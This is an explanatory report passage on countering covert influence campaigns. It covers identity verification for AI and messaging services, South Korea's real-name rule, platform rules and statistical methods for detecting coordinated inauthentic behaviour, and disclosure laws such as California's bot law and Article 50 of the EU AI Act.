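The more elaborate checks of autumn 2026 concern cybersecurity. On 6 October Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access for security professionals. Finding a flaw in software helps both the person who repairs it and the person who exploits it, so Anthropic's general models block most cybersecurity work. Verified customers get models with fewer blocks. The conditions, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists, become stricter with each tier:

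| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business verification and a description of the work | No default limit |
| Red Team Access, for authorised attacks on systems | Organisations only | Also proof of professional standing, such as accreditation or certified testers | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access, for testing critical infrastructure | Organisations only | Also authority to test such systems; the US government takes part in the review | Up to 25 |

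In addition to verification, Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, with a few exceptions, so that it can monitor for misuse. It also bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and election interference.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check. They also need a hardware security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present at login. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to get one, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Under any vetting scheme, approval makes an account worth stealing, and the key helps guard against that theft. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains the rule as a way to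 protect verified defenders' accounts.

Resellers are another way around a check. If a service passes its customers' requests on to OpenAI, OpenAI knows the service but not the customers, so someone it has banned can return as one of them. Since 20 November 2026, operators of services that give others direct access to OpenAI's models have needed its approval. They must also investigate suspected misuse, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*. Apps that use a model only within their own features do not need approval.

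These schemes would hardly have hindered Data Center Bandwagon, because any ordinary account can produce short comments and neither company routinely requires identification for that. Verification does not help an honest campaign much either, since OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messages applies to verified candidates and anonymous users alike. A vetted tier for political campaigns would be possible in principle, and American mobile carriers already run something close to one.

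### Registered texts and signed calls

American businesses that use software to send texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers have to register with The Campaign Registry. The business first registers as a "brand", giving its legal name and tax number, which the registry compares with business records. The business then registers each "campaign", which can be anything from appointment reminders to a sales promotion, and provides its purpose, sample messages and an explanation of how recipients agreed to receive them. The vetting result influences how many messages carriers will deliver for that sender.

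Political senders have an extra step. Campaign Verify, a nonpartisan nonprofit, checks a candidate's committee or party against its filings with the election authorities and sends a code to the contact details in those filings. The committee uses the code to get a token, which it submits with its registration. Nobody judges whether its messages are true or fair. A committee that passes can text many voters, subject to the consent rules, and the carriers know who it is.

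Carriers at first charged more for unregistered messages, and in 2023 large messaging providers began blocking them. The effect on spam is hard to isolate. Robokiller, which makes a spam-blocking app, estimated that Americans received 225 billion spam texts in 2022, up from about 88 billion in 2021, while the scheme was still being phased in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received fewer reports of text scams in 2024 than in the peak years, but reported losses reached $470 million, five times the 2020 figure. This could mean that registration removed careless spammers and left the skilled ones, but people report only a fraction of scams, and carriers improved their filters over the same period.

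Registration also depends on senders admitting that they send in bulk, which covert operations need to hide. Determined senders can avoid registering by texting from foreign numbers or using services such as Apple's iMessage, which do not pass through the carriers' texting systems. They can also use SIM farms, racks of equipment that hold thousands of SIM cards and make each card look like a private subscriber. In September 2025 the US Secret Service dismantled a network around New York with more than 100,000 cards.

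Phone calls have a different system, called STIR/SHAKEN, which large American carriers had to adopt by June 2021. It addresses spoofing, in which a caller displays a number they have no right to use. The carrier where a call begins attaches a digital signature and one of three grades. An A means that the carrier knows the customer and knows they may use the number. A B means that it knows the customer but not whether they may use the number, and a C means that it knows only where the call entered its network. The receiving carrier checks the signature and can use the grade to decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious. Older parts of the telephone network cannot carry the signature, so many calls arrive without one.

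Robocalls remained common. YouMail, another maker of call-blocking software, estimated 58.5 billion in 2019, 45.9 billion in the pandemic year of 2020, 50.5 billion in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These totals include wanted calls, such as pharmacy reminders. But complaints to the FTC about unwanted telemarketing calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. Authentication may have contributed, but so may prosecutions, better blocking and scammers' move to text messages. A signature also doesn't show that a call is honest, and TransNexus, a telecoms software company, has repeatedly found valid signatures on robocalls.

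In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The caller ID displayed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, the carrier where the calls began, had given the calls an A. Investigators nevertheless traced them in a little over two weeks, and Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning them. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million. Lingo paid $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully. The grade did not work as a filter because Lingo had not done the check it vouched for, but the records that carriers keep of their customers and of each call's route were good enough for investigators to find the person responsible.

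### Verified people can still deceive

Kramer's case also illustrates a common criticism of identity tests, that a real name does not make a campaign honest. A consultant, a lobbying firm or a government agency can pass every check and then invent a thousand supporters. In an opinion newsletter, *Papers at the Front Door* (2026), Maureen Avis discusses a hacker who, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, used AI tools to attack South Korean banks. CrowdStrike says investigators found him through files he had left open on the internet, and Avis concludes that a register of AI users would have been no better at finding him.

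The example is weaker than Avis suggests. CrowdStrike believes, with moderate confidence, that the man may live in Guangdong, in southern China, and he used Anthropic's Claude Code, which Anthropic does not offer there. A document check might have kept him from that tool, though not from the free Chinese one he used for most of the work. Supporters of identity tests can also reply that they expect a name to limit how many accounts the deceiver controls and help the authorities work out whom to pursue, not to reveal the deception. That reply is good for domestic operators such as Kramer but much weaker for people working for a foreign government, whom American regulators usually cannot reach.

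### Anonymous speech

A more fundamental objection is that honest people sometimes need to speak anonymously. The leading American case is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio. She put her name on some and signed others only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required campaign literature to carry the name and address of the person responsible, and its elections commission fined her $100.

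The Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the Ohio law violated the First Amendment. Ohio had argued that requiring names on leaflets informed voters and prevented fraud. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that voters can judge a leaflet's argument without knowing its author, and that Ohio already had laws against false campaign statements. The ban on anonymity applied even to leaflets that contained nothing false. Stevens described anonymity as "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that people who must sign a document are much less likely to lie in it.

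The ruling limits governments, so it does not stop an AI company or platform from demanding a passport. The majority also accepted that a state's interest in enforcement might justify a narrower identification requirement. Defenders of identity tests say that a company can know a user's name without publishing it, so a verified user may still write under a pseudonym. This would protect a writer like McIntyre from her neighbours but not necessarily from the authorities. Anthropic says it shares verification data outside the company and Persona only when legal process requires it. A dissident whose own government can issue such a demand has reason to worry about that exception.

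McIntyre's case is also awkward for rules against astroturfing. Apart from a little help from her son and a friend, she acted alone, so signing as "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers" made her opposition look like a group's. Anthropic's policy of November 2026 forbids fake personas that mislead people about how widely a view is held. A leaflet like hers would come close to breaking that rule, although the deception was trivial and one woman's leaflets would never have looked like a mass movement. Personhood credentials would suit her better than document checks, because they would limit her to one voice, or a few, without recording who she was.

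### Stored identities

Checking identity documents gives a company data worth stealing. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had attacked an outside customer-service firm and that the government ID photos of about 70,000 users might have leaked. Many of those users had sent their documents to appeal against decisions about their age, and Anthropic now uses ID checks for appeals too. The Next Web reports that Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and dropped it after users objected. In a separate incident, about 2,500 accessible Persona files were found on a US government-authorised system, though it is unclear how sensitive they were. Collecting facial templates also brings legal risk. Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for companies that collect them without proper consent, and Facebook settled a lawsuit under that law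 for $650 million in 2021.

Companies can reduce the danger by deleting the images soon after the check. But a company that deletes everything cannot recognise a banned person who returns, which was the main reason for checking. It could keep only a scrambled version of each document number, but passport numbers are short enough for a thief to scramble every possible number and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the scrambling prevents this, as long as the company keeps the key safe. Personhood credentials avoid most of this problem on the websites people use, but the issuer still needs its own store of data to recognise repeat applicants.

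### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tried an identity test nationwide. From July 2007 the largest websites had to verify people's identities before letting them post, usually with the resident registration number that every citizen has. In 2009 the government extended the rule to sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Sites did not have to display real names, so users could still post under nicknames. YouTube switched off uploads and comments on its Korean version rather than comply.

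The rule was meant to reduce abuse, so the results mainly show whether people behave better when the authorities can name them. The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found that malicious comments made up 13.9 percent of the total in 2007 and 13 percent in 2008. *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho, Kim and Acquisti, 2012), however, found a significant fall in abusive language overall. A study of one popular forum, DC Inside, found that slander hardly changed while the number of participating IP addresses fell by about 70 percent. The rule seems to have discouraged posting much more than abuse.

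It also left websites holding registration numbers. In July 2011, when South Korea had about 50 million people, hackers took the data of 35 million users from SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld.

In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. The judges found no evidence that it had meaningfully reduced illegal posts, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites beyond its reach. They held that the authorities could trace offenders by other means, such as internet addresses, and that the restriction on anonymous speech and the risk of leaks outweighed the benefit. In January 2021 the court also struck down a separate real-name rule for news sites during election campaigns.

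The general rule had also failed to stop a covert political campaign. In 2017 an internal inquiry at the National Intelligence Service found that between 2009 and 2012 the agency had organised up to 30 teams of civilians to post comments supporting the government. The rule was in force for most of that period, but the civilians could comply with it because they were Koreans with their own registration numbers, which was all it required of people who wanted to post.

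## The case for judging coordination

A comment supporting the government is lawful whoever writes it, so a content test would have worked no better than the real-name rule against the civilians who posted for South Korea's intelligence agency. Their comments misled readers because they looked like the opinions of unconnected people when one agency had organised them. Coordination tests examine groups of accounts instead of single posts or people, to find out whether accounts that appear independent are working together.

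Supporters of these tests argue that hidden coordination defines an influence operation. If the comments in Data Center Bandwagon had come from separate, real Americans, there would have been nothing to investigate. Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, made this argument in October 2019 in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*. He wrote that most of what manipulation campaigns share isn't provably false and would be acceptable political speech from authentic users. In his view, the wrong is hiding the organisation behind a campaign, making it look more popular or trustworthy than it is, or evading enforcement.

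Judging coordination also spares a platform from taking sides. The same rule applies to a network that praises a president and one that attacks him, and a user who agrees with the posts can still accept the reason for removing them. In January 2019, Facebook took down two networks from Russia, one targeting Ukraine and the other active in several countries, and said it did so because of their behaviour rather than their posts (Gleicher, 2019, *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia*).

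Coordination is also harder to disguise than content or identity. An operation has to reach many people to matter, which usually takes many accounts acting together. The operators can invent names and vary their wording, but they can't hide the actions that spread the campaign. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) describes a network of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts, including some that promoted cryptocurrency scams. Each account might look normal on its own, but the accounts followed one another, amplified one another's posts and behaved in very similar ways.

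### How Facebook came to judge behaviour

Before the 2016 American presidential election, the large platforms generally had no clear policy against covert influence operations and no team in charge of stopping them, according to François and douek (2021), in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*. Platforms already judged behaviour when they removed spam, and judged actors when they removed terrorist groups. After the election, Congress pressed them to explain how the Internet Research Agency had used their services. The platforms released their findings piecemeal and followed up on one another's leads. Twitter, for example, checked roughly 450 accounts that Facebook had shared and found that 22 had counterparts on its own service.

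Facebook at first justified removals by who ran the pages. When it removed more of the agency's pages in April 2018, its security chief, Alex Stamos, wrote that it did so solely because the agency controlled them. That reasoning is only useful once somebody has identified the organisation. In July 2018 Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which could apply to an operator it had not yet named. A few months later, Gleicher and Rodriguez (2018) reported in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook* that most of the inauthentic activity on Facebook was spam, usually motivated by money rather than politics.

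In October 2019 Facebook gave the rule its own section and a more exact definition. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the current version of the policy, includes a change log that goes back to that wording, so it is possible to compare the two:

| Element | October 2019 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Several accounts, pages, groups or events working in concert | A network of inauthentic accounts or pages under the control of the same person or people |
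| What they deceive others about | The identity, purpose or origin of whoever they represent; the purpose of an audience; the source of content; its popularity | The identity or origin of an audience or of whoever they represent |
| Role of fakes | Fake accounts are central | False identities are central |
| Sophistication | No separate condition | Operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic |
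| Foreign operations | A separate category, for work on behalf of a foreign actor | A separate category, for operators outside the audience's country |
| Government operations | A separate category, together with foreign ones | No separate category |

Both versions also cover networks that aim to evade enforcement. For some years the rule focused on politics. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) defined the offence as coordinated efforts "to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal". The current rule doesn't mention public debate, so on a plain reading it could cover a sophisticated network of fake investment advisers. But it is narrower in another way, because its list no longer includes deceiving people about how popular something is. A company that buys thousands of fake likes for its own signed posts may therefore fall outside this rule, although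 Meta's spam rules could still apply.

The rule has never been entirely neutral about actors. Gleicher set out harsher penalties for foreign and government operations in the same post in which he said that Facebook did not base its actions on who was behind a campaign. For a domestic campaign, Facebook would remove the accounts, pages and groups directly involved. For a foreign or government one, it would also remove everything else on the platform that belonged to the people and organisations responsible. The current policy also contains a ban that depends on who is speaking and what they say, rather than on coordination. A government that has blocked social media for a sustained period may not use its official accounts to deny that it has attacked another state.

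### Gaps in the takedown reports

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a platform applies such a rule evenly, and their main evidence is the platforms' public reports. By 31 August 2021 Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65, Twitter 38 and Reddit three. François and douek warn against reading these figures as a count of the operations on each service, because the companies were not counting the same things. Twitter's public archive included only campaigns that the company could reliably attribute to a government or a state-linked actor. Google had never published a precise definition of what it counted.

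Some campaigns appeared in one company's reports but not in another's. Facebook disclosed two American campaigns, one linked to Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, and one linked to Roger Stone, a political consultant and ally of Donald Trump. Both had spread to other platforms, but neither Google nor Twitter listed them. Google and Twitter reported a large Chinese campaign, which researchers call Spamouflage, under their influence operation policies, but Facebook did not.

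François and douek were most concerned about the boundary with spam. When a platform classed a campaign as an influence operation, it published a description and sometimes data. If it classed the same campaign as spam, it only counted it among many millions of removals. A company could avoid scrutiny by calling a campaign spam, or look vigilant by calling it an influence operation. Governments also had an interest in the outcome. In one case, French officials sent Facebook evidence of Russian campaigns in Africa. Facebook also removed a network there that it linked to people associated with the French military.

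Facebook tried to report on cases near the boundary. In the October 2020 *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher (2020) presented what he called notable examples of deception that fell short of the coordinated kind, and promised more. A year later, François and douek found that no second report had followed. The main reports have also become less frequent. Facebook began publishing them monthly in 2020, while Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* introduces a single threat report for two quarters. Readers can see some of the networks a platform removed, but they can't check its neutrality because they can't see the similar ones it examined and left alone.

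### How software finds coordination

Much of the research on detection follows a common procedure. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) surveys 125 papers and breaks the network-based methods into steps. An analyst first selects the accounts to examine, often the most active ones, because comparing every pair among a million accounts would take about 500 billion comparisons. The analyst then chooses a trace, which is an action that two accounts can have in common, such as sharing the same link, reposting the same post or publishing nearly identical text. Many methods count a match only if the two actions happen within a set time of each other, which ranges from a second to a week in the published work.

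The next step is to measure how similar each pair of accounts is. Suppose that five accounts, A to E, have all shared a leading newspaper's story about electricity prices. A and B have also shared the same three articles from an obscure website. C has shared the first two of those articles. D has shared the third, plus two links that nobody else shared, and E has shared one link that nobody else shared. A common measure, called cosine similarity, gives each link a weight *w* and calculates

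similarity of X and Y = (sum of *w*² over links both shared) / √(sum of *w*² over X's links × sum of *w*² over Y's links)

If every link has a weight of 1, all five accounts look somewhat alike because they all shared the newspaper story. Researchers therefore often give popular items less weight, for example by setting *w* = ln(5/*n*), where *n* is the number of the five accounts that shared the link. The newspaper story then has a weight of 0, each article from the obscure site 0.51, and each link that only one account shared 1.61.

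| Pair | Links in common | Similarity with equal weights | Similarity with popular links discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A and C, B and C | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| A and D, B and D | 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| C and E | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| E with A, B or D | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |

The software then draws a network with a line between each pair whose similarity is above zero, and removes the lines that fall below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the lines between A, B and C remain, and a clustering program returns those three as a coordinated group. A cut-off of 0.1 would add D to the group, and a cut-off of 0.9 would leave only A and B.

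No principle settles where the cut-off should be. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, kept the top 1 percent of lines when they studied retweets about the 2019 British general election. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, used the same 11 million tweets but raised the cut-off in small steps and tracked how the groups changed. This gives each group a degree of coordination instead of a yes or no, which is more informative for a researcher. A platform deciding whether to ban accounts still needs a cut-off.

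Cinelli and colleagues found that coordinated accounts retweeted sooner than others, were closer to the original tweet in the retweet chain and drew in slightly more people. This gives some support to the idea that coordination helps a message spread. But they classed accounts as coordinated if they were the most similar to one another, and during an election these probably included many sincere party activists.

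### When coordination is too faint to find

A cluster may also arise by chance. Iannucci and colleagues, who calculated the minimum level of coordination that any method can detect, test for this statistically. For each item that two accounts both acted on, they measure the average time between the two accounts' actions. They then redraw the timestamps at random 100 times and count how many redraws give an average gap at least as small. If four do, the p-value, roughly the probability of seeing such closeness by chance, is (4 + 1) / (100 + 1), or about 0.05. They combine the p-values for all the items that the pair shares, and the pair's score is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the combined p-value. The score averages 1 for independent accounts and is about 3 when *p* is 0.05.

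The result depends on what "at random" means. The two simplest versions spread the redrawn actions evenly, one over the period when the account was in use and the other over the period when the kind of action was. A third version keeps each account's daily habits, so that two people who both post at lunchtime don't look suspicious. A fourth keeps the pattern of interest in each item, so that two people who both react to breaking news don't look suspicious. Iannucci and colleagues applied all four to 26 known operations and seven kinds of trace. With the two simple versions, 81 and 84 percent of the combinations of operation and trace were easy to detect, compared with 54 percent with daily habits and 36 percent with the pattern of interest. The stricter versions flag fewer innocent users, but they also miss an operation that posts as soon as a story breaks.

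The minimum level that any method needs is the lower of two limits in the theory. For a group of *k* accounts hidden among *n*, whose signal is how far the average score of its pairs exceeds 1, the formula is:

lower limit = the smaller of √(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)) and √2 × *n* / *k*²

Above the upper limit, at least one of two fast tests can detect it:

upper limit = the smaller of √*n* / (*k* − 1) and √(2*n*(*n* − 1)) / (*k*(*k* − 1))

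Between the two limits, both fast tests fail. An exhaustive search might still succeed in part of this range, but it would have to compare every possible group of *k* accounts, which is not feasible on real data. For a platform with a million accounts, the formulas give these approximate limits:

| Size of hidden group | No method works below | Fast tests work above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 | 10 |
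| 1,000 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

A signal of 0.12 is very faint, corresponding to a typical p-value of about 0.33, compared with 0.37 for independent accounts. A thousand accounts would need a signal about eight times as strong for the fast tests to detect them. The gap between the limits closes only when the group reaches roughly 10,000 accounts, or 1 percent of the platform. A small, patient operation may therefore leave too weak a trace in its timing for software to find, even if its posts would look suspicious to someone who already knew where to look.

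Combining several kinds of trace should lower both limits. If an operation leaves *M* independent traces of equal strength, adding up their scores multiplies the signal by *M* but the random variation by only √*M*, which divides both limits by √*M*. With four traces, the lower limit for 1,000 accounts drops from 0.12 to 0.06.

In the 26 real operations, the gain was smaller than this. The theory assumes that every pair of accounts can be compared on every trace, but the average pair shared only 1.34 of the seven. Different members of an operation also did different jobs, so a trace that was strong for some was absent for others. Combining the traces made an operation easy to detect only when at least one trace alone had already done so. The groups the software picked out of the combined data also consisted mostly of ordinary accounts, with a median precision between 4 and 22 percent.

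Single traces did better. Iannucci and colleagues' best method outperformed all 20 earlier methods tried on the same operations. Even so, where theory predicted easy detection, it typically recovered only about a third of an operation's accounts. The real figure may be lower, because a platform had already caught all 26 operations, so the data may leave out operators who hide their timing better.

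### Honest groups coordinate too

Suppose A, B and C in the worked example belong to a residents' association and get their links from its newsletter. They would have the same similarity scores as three personas run by one operator. This is the main objection to coordination tests, and getting better at detecting coordination doesn't answer it. Nizzoli and colleagues treat coordination and inauthenticity as separate properties. Activists often coordinate openly as themselves, while a single fake account can deceive people without coordinating with anyone. In 2020, Nizzoli and colleagues knew of no successful attempt to separate authentic from inauthentic coordination automatically, and they cited an experiment in which earlier methods failed to do so. Cinelli and colleagues also describe results on this question as limited, but results on detecting coordination itself as good.

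*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found 11 coordinated groups among accounts that posted about the start of the war in 2023. Several looked like open organising, including one centred on the Ahmadiyya, a Muslim religious movement, while others looked more like influence operations. Because both kinds showed the same pattern of coordinated retweeting, the paper concluded that detecting coordination is not a sufficient basis for moderation. Political campaigns also routinely enlist supporters in coordinated efforts on social media, according to Shannon McGregor of the University of North Carolina, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*.

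Facebook responded by requiring fake accounts as well as coordination. This protects the residents' association, but it lets some deceptive campaigns through. In October 2019 the journalist Judd Legum reported on 14 large Facebook pages that presented themselves as independent while sending readers to the Daily Wire, a conservative news site. They published the same articles simultaneously with identical text, so a detection program would have given them scores close to 1. Facebook said the pages did not meet its threshold because the accounts behind them were not fake. Months after Legum's report, it acknowledged that they had broken a separate rule on sponsored content.

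In Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020), douek used this case to argue that the rule was less neutral than it sounded. Coordination and authenticity are matters of degree, so someone has to decide how much coordination or inauthenticity breaks the rule. She asked how many accounts make a network, and whether lying about one's location or financial ties makes an account fake. Her other example was a prank in June 2020, when teenagers on TikTok reserved tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa without planning to attend, and deleted their videos to hide the scheme. Facebook's head of security said this fell outside its definition, because the teenagers had not used fake accounts or misled people on Facebook itself. She doubted that the public would have been as amused if supporters of the QAnon conspiracy theory had done the same to a Biden rally.

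She did not conclude that platforms should abandon the rule or make exceptions for good causes. She wanted them to define the offence publicly and in advance, so that outsiders could check whether they applied it consistently. But she suspected that no definition would be entirely clear, and thought that changing the algorithms that reward coordinated posting might do more good. Facebook partly agreed that the question was too big for one company. Its *July 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) called for society to discuss more broadly what counts as acceptable political advocacy.

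Some researchers would replace deception with harm as the second condition. Cinelli and colleagues consider harm more relevant than deception to the study of manipulation. Mannocci and colleagues treat the two as independent. During the Arab Spring, protesters who coordinated online hid their identities from their governments, so a rule against deception could apply to them. An organised hate group whose members use their real names would not break that rule. Platforms have tried to cover such groups with separate policies. In 2021 Twitter introduced a rule on "coordinated harmful activity", and Facebook introduced one on networks of mainly authentic users who organise to break its rules and cause harm.

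People disagree about harm along political lines. Mannocci and colleagues give the example of a boycott, which its target may see as an attack and its supporters as legitimate activism. A platform that has to settle such disputes loses the neutrality that made judging coordination attractive. Deception is a better second condition than harm for an influence operation rule, because whether an account belongs to the person it claims to represent is at least a question of fact. Protesters who hide their names would still need an exception like the one Malkamäki and colleagues make.

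Inauthenticity is often hard to establish, though. Researchers commonly estimate it by scoring how automated an account looks, but Nizzoli and colleagues found that coordination and automation were unrelated. The South Korean civilians typed their own comments and would probably have scored as human. Conclusive evidence usually comes from login records, payments or leaked instructions. Platforms hold the login records and seldom share them, so a journalist who finds a suspicious cluster can't normally prove that its accounts are fake.

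Some campaigns deceive people without false identities. Michael Bloomberg's 2020 presidential campaign paid influencers to post memes and had employees tweet identical messages, and platforms struggled to decide how to respond. The influencers were real people with real accounts. To judge one of their memes, a reader mainly needed to know that the campaign had paid for it, but Meta's current definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour doesn't cover hidden payment on its own.

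## The case for requiring disclosure

Disclosure rules let anyone automate messages, coordinate accounts or pay influencers, and penalise only those who hide it. A line naming the Bloomberg campaign under each of its memes, for example, would have told readers what they needed to know, and no platform would have had to remove anything. An enforcer has to establish who was behind a message and whether the audience could see that, but doesn't have to judge whether the message was true or its sender meant well.

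Disclosure hurts honest senders much less than covert ones. A charity that automates its appeals loses little by admitting it, and its name probably helps. The comments in Data Center Bandwagon would have been useless if they had been labelled as the work of a contractor in China. This difference is also why Malkamäki and colleagues gave every kind of disclosed campaign the same mild rating.

Labels can also help investigators, because a missing label becomes a clue. Suppose that 1,000 networks of accounts on a platform post in a coordinated way and 20 of them are covert. An investigator who picks a network at random has a 2 percent chance of finding a covert one. If 90 percent of the 980 honest networks label themselves and none of the covert ones do, 118 networks remain unlabelled, and picking from those raises the chance to 17 percent. If only 20 percent of the honest networks label themselves,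 804 remain unlabelled and the chance is 2.5 percent. The benefit to investigators therefore depends on how many honest networks comply.

### Four things a label can reveal

"Disclosure" can refer to several different facts. Imagine that a power company pays a consultancy to oppose a local ban on data centres. The consultancy runs 12 accounts with names like those of residents' groups, and software writes and publishes all the posts. Each of the following labels would be true, and each would leave the other facts hidden:

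| Label on every post | What readers learn | What they may still believe |
|---|---|---|
| "Automated account" | Software is posting | A residents' group set up the software |
| "Paid for by" the power company | Who funds the campaign | Twelve separate groups accepted its money |
| "Run by" the consultancy | Who organises the campaign | The consultancy is acting on its own account |
| "One of 12 linked accounts" | The voices are not independent | Residents run all 12 together |

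Which fact needs to be disclosed depends on the deception. For Bloomberg's memes, it was that they were paid for. For the South Korean comments, it was the intelligence agency's role. Labeling those comments "automated" would have been false, because civilians typed them. In Data Center Bandwagon, a label saying that AI had written a comment would have left readers believing that a real homeowner had used ChatGPT to write it. Most of the new laws nevertheless concern whether a machine is involved.

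### California's bot law

California's law on undeclared bots took effect in July 2019. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts do not come from a person. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it an offence to use a bot to communicate with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The purpose must be to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. A clear and conspicuous statement that the account is a bot removes the liability.

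California's law still depends on motive, because a prosecutor has to prove an intention to mislead and a purpose behind it. A bot with an invented name that posts accurate reasons to support a candidate might not break the law, because it deceives readers about what it is but arguably not about the content. An account whose owner pastes in AI-written text by hand is probably not a bot. The law would not have covered the comments about electricity bills, because they promoted no sale and mentioned no vote.

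The law sets no penalty of its own. It also gives individuals no right to sue, although regulators and plaintiffs may try to use California's unfair competition law, according to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*. An older state rule on automated phone calls requires callers to disclose more about who they are. Before a recording plays, a live person must explain the nature of the call, give the name, address and telephone number of any organisation they represent, and ask for consent, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of a bill to strengthen the bot law.

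The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have covered any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, including accounts that post the output of generative AI. Anyone using such a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure it identified itself as a bot at first contact and answered truthfully when asked whether it was human. Each violation would have cost $1,000. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025.

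In September 2026 the state adopted a narrower rule on customer-service chatbots. Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a customer is likely to mistake it for a person. Fines are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The official summary of that law, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, still describes the 2019 rule on bots as existing law.

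### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone further with Article 50 of its AI Act, which sets transparency duties that have applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation in July 2026 delayed one of them. According to EUR-Lex, companies whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December, now past, to mark the output in a form that software can read. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains.

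Three of the duties in the European Commission's *Article 50* are relevant to political messaging:

- The provider of an AI system, usually the company that developed it, must design it so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious.
- The provider must also add the machine-readable marks to synthetic text, images, audio and video.
- The deployer, meaning whoever uses the system professionally, must label deepfakes. It must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

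Detailed guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July apply the first duty to AI bots on social networks. They also require AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. The article itself does not explicitly require agents to disclose whom they act for, and this addition brings the rule much closer to revealing who is behind a message. The first duty does not apply if a person properly reviews an AI-written message and sends it, so a constituent who approves a letter drafted by Resistbot would have nothing to disclose under that duty.

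The exemption for human review is harder to claim for published text. The reviewer must examine the substance and check the facts, not just correct the spelling. The exemption no longer applies if anyone uses AI to alter the substance after the review. People acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity have no labelling duty, even when they post deepfakes on social media.

If Data Center Bandwagon had targeted Europeans, its comments would probably have needed a label. The guidelines count opinions on political and economic questions as informing the public, and they cover deployers outside the EU who foresee that people in the EU will see the output. The label would have disclosed only that AI wrote the text, so the operators could still have posted as invented homeowners. Article 50 would not have applied if they had typed the comments themselves.

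### Who pays and who gives the orders

Older laws deal with money and control. American federal election rules require a "paid for by" notice on advertisements that expressly call for a federal candidate's election or defeat, or that ask for contributions. Political committees must also identify themselves on their websites and in mailings of more than 500 substantially similar emails. Since March 2023, the Federal Election Commission has applied the advertising rule online to messages that someone pays to place on another person's website, app or advertising platform. A candidate's supporters must therefore label one such advertisement on X, but the rule requires no notice on a thousand free posts from invented voters. It also doesn't cover comments that mention no candidate.

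The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since 10 October 2025, is broader. It requires each advertisement to carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor and any election or legislative process it concerns. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising on their services in the EU, both citing legal uncertainty. The regulation also restricts the use of personal data for targeting, so disclosure was only part of their complaint. Still, campaigners who operate openly lost a channel that the rule was supposed to leave available to them.

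The Foreign Agents Registration Act, a 1938 American law, comes closest to making concealment the offence. It applies to people who conduct political activities or public relations in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal, which can be a government, party, company or individual. These agents can say what they like, but they must register with the Justice Department within ten days of agreeing to act, file copies of their material within 48 hours of distributing it, and put a conspicuous notice on it.

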